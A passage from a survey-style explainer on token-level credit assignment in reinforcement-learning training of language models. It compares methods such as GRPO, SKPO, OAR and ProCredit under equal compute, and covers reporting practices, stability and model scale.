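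Having a smaller model write the continuations also saves computation. In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) compared models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and found that the smaller one estimated success about as accurately and ran much faster. They only needed to determine which of two possible steps was better, and that is easier than measuring each step's value.

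But a token's effect depends on which model continues the text. On two difficult benchmarks, AIME 2024 and a set of graduate-level science questions, the small model performed so much worse than the model being trained that Xiong and colleagues went back to generating continuations with the latter. They therefore lost the compute savings on the problems with the longest continuations.

Once trained, a learned predictor doesn't need continuations, but its errors can be large and, unlike sampling noise, don't average out. When Chen, Sun and colleagues trained a predictor on the same continuations that C3 used, its rankings correlated with the 16-continuation reference at only 0.29, compared with 0.69 for C3.

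For long problems, Li suggests predicting the logarithm of the success probability V. In the chain of choices, log V at one point is log p plus log V at the next, so the predictor learns a series of moderate steps instead of having to distinguish between tiny probabilities. An error of 0.05 makes no practical difference when the success probability is 0.5, but it hides the difference between 0.001 and 0.002. Li predicts that such predictors will have an advantage and leaves this for future experiments to test.

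Gradient approximations such as OAR-G save even more compute. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a token's internal representation, while replacing a word is a large change. It also can't capture how the replacement changes the text that follows, because the model generates that text through discrete random choices. Of these methods, only sampling continuations measures a token's total effect instead of predicting it.

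## Does finer credit train a better model for the same compute?

The compute used to measure credit could instead go toward generating more responses and training on them. Finer credit is worth measuring only if it improves the model more than those extra responses would.

### What a fair comparison keeps equal

According to Zhang, a valid comparison should change only the credit method. The base model, data, optimizer, number of responses, verifier, replay method and plan for measuring uncertainty must stay the same, as must total compute, including every extra continuation and forward pass.

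Beliaev uses a simple formula to count compute for a model with N parameters:

FLOPs = 2 · N · D_samp + 6 · N · D_upd

FLOPs are arithmetic operations, D_samp is the number of tokens the model processes while generating responses, and D_upd is the number it trains on. Generating and training on a response of L tokens takes 8NL operations, while generating L tokens of discarded continuations takes 2NL. In the earlier example with 20 cut points and eight continuations at each, measuring one response required generating 80 times its length in tokens, which takes 160NL operations. With the same compute, we could generate and train on 20 more responses.

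Operation counts don't translate directly into time, so it is useful to report both. By this formula, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations in an ordinary training step. But when Khandoga and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, generation took 42.4 seconds per step, and the rest of the step, excluding the masking measurements, took 7.1 seconds.

Beliaev's accounting is careful, but its budget excludes a one-time calibration that generates roughly 37,000 responses, compared with about 57,000 for the ordinary GRPO run. If the calibration responses were as long as the training ones, including them would add about 16% to the budget.

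Comparing methods after equal numbers of steps can reverse their ranking. Suppose finer credit takes 1.74 times as long per step as uniform credit, as Khandoga and colleagues' importance weights did on Qwen2.5-3B. The accuracies here are invented:

| Training steps | Uniform credit | Finer credit |
|---|---|---|
| 287 | 80% | 82% |
| 500 | 83% | 84% |
| 870 | 85% | not run |

After 500 steps each, finer credit leads by a point, but its steps take longer. In the time uniform credit takes to complete 500 steps, finer credit completes 287 and is a point behind. In the time finer credit needs for 500 steps, uniform credit completes 870 and leads 85% to 84%.

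Khandoga and colleagues say that their method does at least as well as DAPO in equal time, but their results tables compare runs with equal numbers of steps. The result also depends on the stopping point. On programming problems, their method was 1.1 points ahead of DAPO after 25 steps and 2.9 points behind after 250.

Several training runs are necessary because results vary a lot between runs. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent three times with DAPO, and its success rate had a standard deviation of 5.6 points. If two methods both vary this much, the difference between their three-run averages has a standard error of about 4.6 points.

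A fair test also needs controls for the side effects of uneven weights. Shuffling a method's weights among the tokens of each response keeps their average and spread but removes the information about which tokens matter. Inverting the weights tests whether their direction matters.

The average size of the weights can also matter. In Khandoga and colleagues' runs, 26.3% of tokens had weights of at least 3.3 and received 42.5% of the total weight. The average weight was therefore between 2.0 and 2.5, compared with 1 in ordinary DAPO. Their random control had an average weight of about 2.25 and did no better than DAPO overall, so larger weights alone probably don't explain the gain.

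Tuning uses compute too. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, for example, OAR beat GRPO with only some of the thresholds tried. A fair test would give GRPO as many tuning runs as its competitor.

### What researchers disclose

Zhang checked how well researchers meet these standards in a 2026 survey of credit assignment for language models. The audit covers the full text of 42 papers, 15 of them on reasoning and the rest on agents:

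| What Zhang looked for | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that credits whole attempts | 40 yes, 2 no |
| Same model, data and budget | 19 yes, 21 partly, 2 not applicable |
| A test that removes or changes the credit method | 39 yes, 3 no |
| Extra cost of the credit method | 21 as a number, 2 as a related number, 12 in words, 6 not reported, 1 not applicable |
| Uncertainty | 10 repeated training, 7 repeated only the evaluation, 2 used other statistics, 2 unclear, 21 not reported |

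Only one of the 15 reasoning papers repeated its training runs. Most gains in this field could therefore be partly luck, and readers usually can't tell how much of a gain is luck.

Zhang also recorded how researchers re-ran text or environments, but gives no total. The 42 papers are not a random sample. The audit measures reporting, so a poorly reported method may still work well.

### The gains so far

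The table below lists each method's gains over its own baseline, in percentage points unless stated otherwise. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (Teng, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) proposed one of these methods, SKPO, which measures credit at only one point in a response.

| Method | Evidence | Model size | Benchmark | Gain | Was compute matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
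| VinePPO | Continuations | 1.1B, 7B | MATH | Reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 and 1.5 times sooner | Compared by time |
| SRPO | Resets | 14B | Olympiad problems | +0.5 | Roughly equal responses |
| SKPO | Continuations from one cut | 7B | Average of eight | +12.3 | Equal responses, similar time |
| Importance weights | Masking | 1.7B–3B | GSM8K | +0.8 to +1.1 | No, 32–74% more time |
| OAR-P | Masking | 7B | MATH500 | +2.6 | No, updates took 4.2 times as long |
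| OAR-G | Gradient approximation | 7B | MATH500 | +2.9 | No, updates took 1.4 times as long |
| TEMPO | Shared prefixes | 4B | MATH | +3.4 | No extra sampling |
| Top 20% by entropy | Observational | 32B | AIME 2025 | +11.0 | No extra sampling |
| CreditFilter | Observational | 8B | AIME 2024 | +10.5 | No, trained on about twice as many tokens |
| HP-RLVR | Hindsight | 8B | Mathematics | +2.7 | Equal steps, less time |

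We can't rank the methods from this table because their baselines differ too much. For example, the OAR and SKPO experiments both trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the DAPO mathematics problems, using eight responses per problem. GRPO scored 80.8% on MATH problems in the OAR experiments but 63.8% in the SKPO experiments. SKPO scored 80.8%, which is 17 points above its own baseline but the same as GRPO's score in the OAR experiments.

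The OAR version of GRPO used DAPO's looser clipping limit, and the teams' other settings differed too. Zhang removed a list of gains from the survey because such differences make a ranking invalid.

Comparisons within a single experiment are more useful. *Hierarchical Credit Assignment for RLVR on Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) compares several credit methods with the same GRPO baseline. All of them beat GRPO on average, but some did worse in particular cases. For example, an entropy method lowered Qwen3-1.7B-Base's score on MATH500, and GRPO-λ lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's score on AIME 2024.

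The paper's own method, HARA, outperformed the others, and its token-level version beat its sequence-level version on most datasets and models. But the developers of one of the competing methods ran this comparison, so it was not independent. The same is true of the OAR comparison and of Pan and colleagues' rerun of the masking method.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) isolates the effect of token-level credit more cleanly. When training uses several rewards at once, uniform credit gives each token the sum of all the advantages. The paper's method, MRTPO, computes the same advantages as its baseline but assigns each reward's advantage to the tokens relevant to that reward. MRTPO had the best average on all three tasks and all six models.

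This is good evidence that token-level credit can help when different rewards concern different parts of a response. But separating a format reward from a correctness reward, for example, may be much easier than finding which of 20,000 tokens led to a correct answer.

### The case for uniform credit

Uniform credit gives the right update on average, at least without clipping, and needs no extra measurements or token weights to tune. It can also do well despite considerable waste. When Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, 49% of GRPO's recorded gradients were zero. HP-RLVR had none, yet GRPO was more accurate, though slower.

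Other improvements to GRPO may help as much as finer credit. The SKPO experiments included CISPO, which keeps uniform credit but changes the clipping. These are the averages over six sets of mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.3% |
| CISPO | 47.0% |
| SKPO | 48.7% |
| SKPO with one outcome as the opening's reward | 46.6% |
| SKPO without a second look at the problem | 44.5% |

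SKPO cuts a response somewhere in its first half, shows the model the opening followed by the original problem, and samples eight continuations. The opening's reward is the average result of those continuations. Replacing this average with a single outcome lowered accuracy by about 2 points, so the more precise credit explains a small part of SKPO's 14-point gain over GRPO. CISPO achieved most of that gain without any finer credit.

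We could also use the extra compute to sample more responses, but there is little evidence on how much this helps. Beliaev doubled GRPO's group size from 8 to 16 and halved the number of steps to keep compute equal. Accuracy rose from 30.1% to 31.7% on hard held-out problems and from 63.7% to 64.2% on MATH500. Both gains are within the margin of error, and the run with 16 responses used only one seed. Many of the training problems were ones the model rarely solved, so the extra responses would often have been wrong too.

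A better baseline, such as Li and colleagues' position-dependent one, may reduce noise more efficiently than larger groups.

Zhang found no systematic study of whether a fixed amount of compute is better used for more responses or finer credit. Zhang expects more responses to work better for short reasoning and finer credit to become worthwhile as attempts get longer. This seems reasonable because uniform credit gets noisier with length, but the compute needed for continuations also grows rather steeply with length.

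### Can finer credit make training less stable?

Teng and colleagues argue that the instability of finer credit may outweigh its benefits over a long training run. In a simulation, they gave eight prefixes different success probabilities, estimated those probabilities from continuations, and checked whether the estimates put every prefix on the correct side of the group average. When the true probabilities were close together, the chance of getting all eight right was below 50% even with 512 continuations per prefix.

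This is a demanding test. Even if each of the eight signs had an independent 90% chance of being right, all eight would be right only 43% of the time.

They also examined prefixes from actual responses. With eight continuations per prefix, the estimated advantages of early tokens often had the wrong sign more than half the time. The estimates were consistently better than GRPO's only with about 512 or more continuations per prefix. The errors were worst in groups with both correct and wrong responses, which are the only groups GRPO can learn from.

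The comparison with GRPO is puzzling, however. A response's final reward is the result of one continuation from each of its prefixes. The average reward of eight fresh continuations has an eighth of the variance, so it should usually estimate a prefix's value better. GRPO's reward could still be closer to the true value in a particular group by chance.

Wrong signs are also less harmful than they sound if the estimates are unbiased, because their errors then average out over many updates, as GRPO's do. Teng and colleagues measured estimation errors but did not train a model with credit from continuations at every token. VinePPO, which used nine continuations at each reasoning step, did better than GRPO in training. The simulation is stronger evidence of a compute problem, because hundreds of continuations per prefix would be far too many for ordinary training.

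### Turns and tokens

Ma and colleagues tested different units of credit on agents. Their agents completed tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, where automatic checks determine whether a task is finished. In ProCredit, the checks run again after every turn, and the turn earns a reward for any increase in the share of checks passed. These are the average success rates on one of the two test sets, over three training runs:

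| How credit was assigned | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only (GRPO) | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Final progress added to the whole attempt's score | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Progress credited by turn | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Each turn's progress reward spread over its tokens | 63.2% | 74.6% | 78.5% |

Crediting each turn for its progress worked better than adding progress to the whole attempt's score, so finer credit helped when the checks provided information about each turn. Spreading the reward over tokens gave worse results than turn-level credit for the two smaller models and about the same results for the largest. The token-level results for the 9B model varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

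The token version adds no information about which tokens mattered. If a turn earns a progress reward r, the token version subtracts r · k/n from the credit of the token at position k out of n. Suppose a turn passes a check by setting an alarm to 06:00. The first token keeps nearly all of the reward, while the last gets none, even if it is part of "06:00". All of the turn's tokens come before the reward and could have helped to earn it, so the ordinary policy gradient would credit each one with the full amount. The experiment is therefore evidence against an arbitrary split among tokens, but provides little evidence about measured token credit.

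### Larger models

Evidence on larger models is mixed. ProCredit's lead over the best method that used only final outcomes shrank from 4.1 points at 4B to 1.2 at 9B and 0.2 at 35B. On the second test set, which included unfamiliar apps, the lead was 3.9, 0.7 and 1.4 points at the same three sizes. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models fail less often, so progress rewards have less missing information to supply. The gains might return on harder tasks.

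Khandoga and colleagues, who tested models of up to 3 billion parameters, also suggest that larger models may need less explicit help with credit. But when Wang, Yu and colleagues trained only on the highest-entropy tokens, where the model is most uncertain, their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, benefited most. Entropy doesn't measure credit, so this result may reflect better exploration in larger models instead of better credit assignment.
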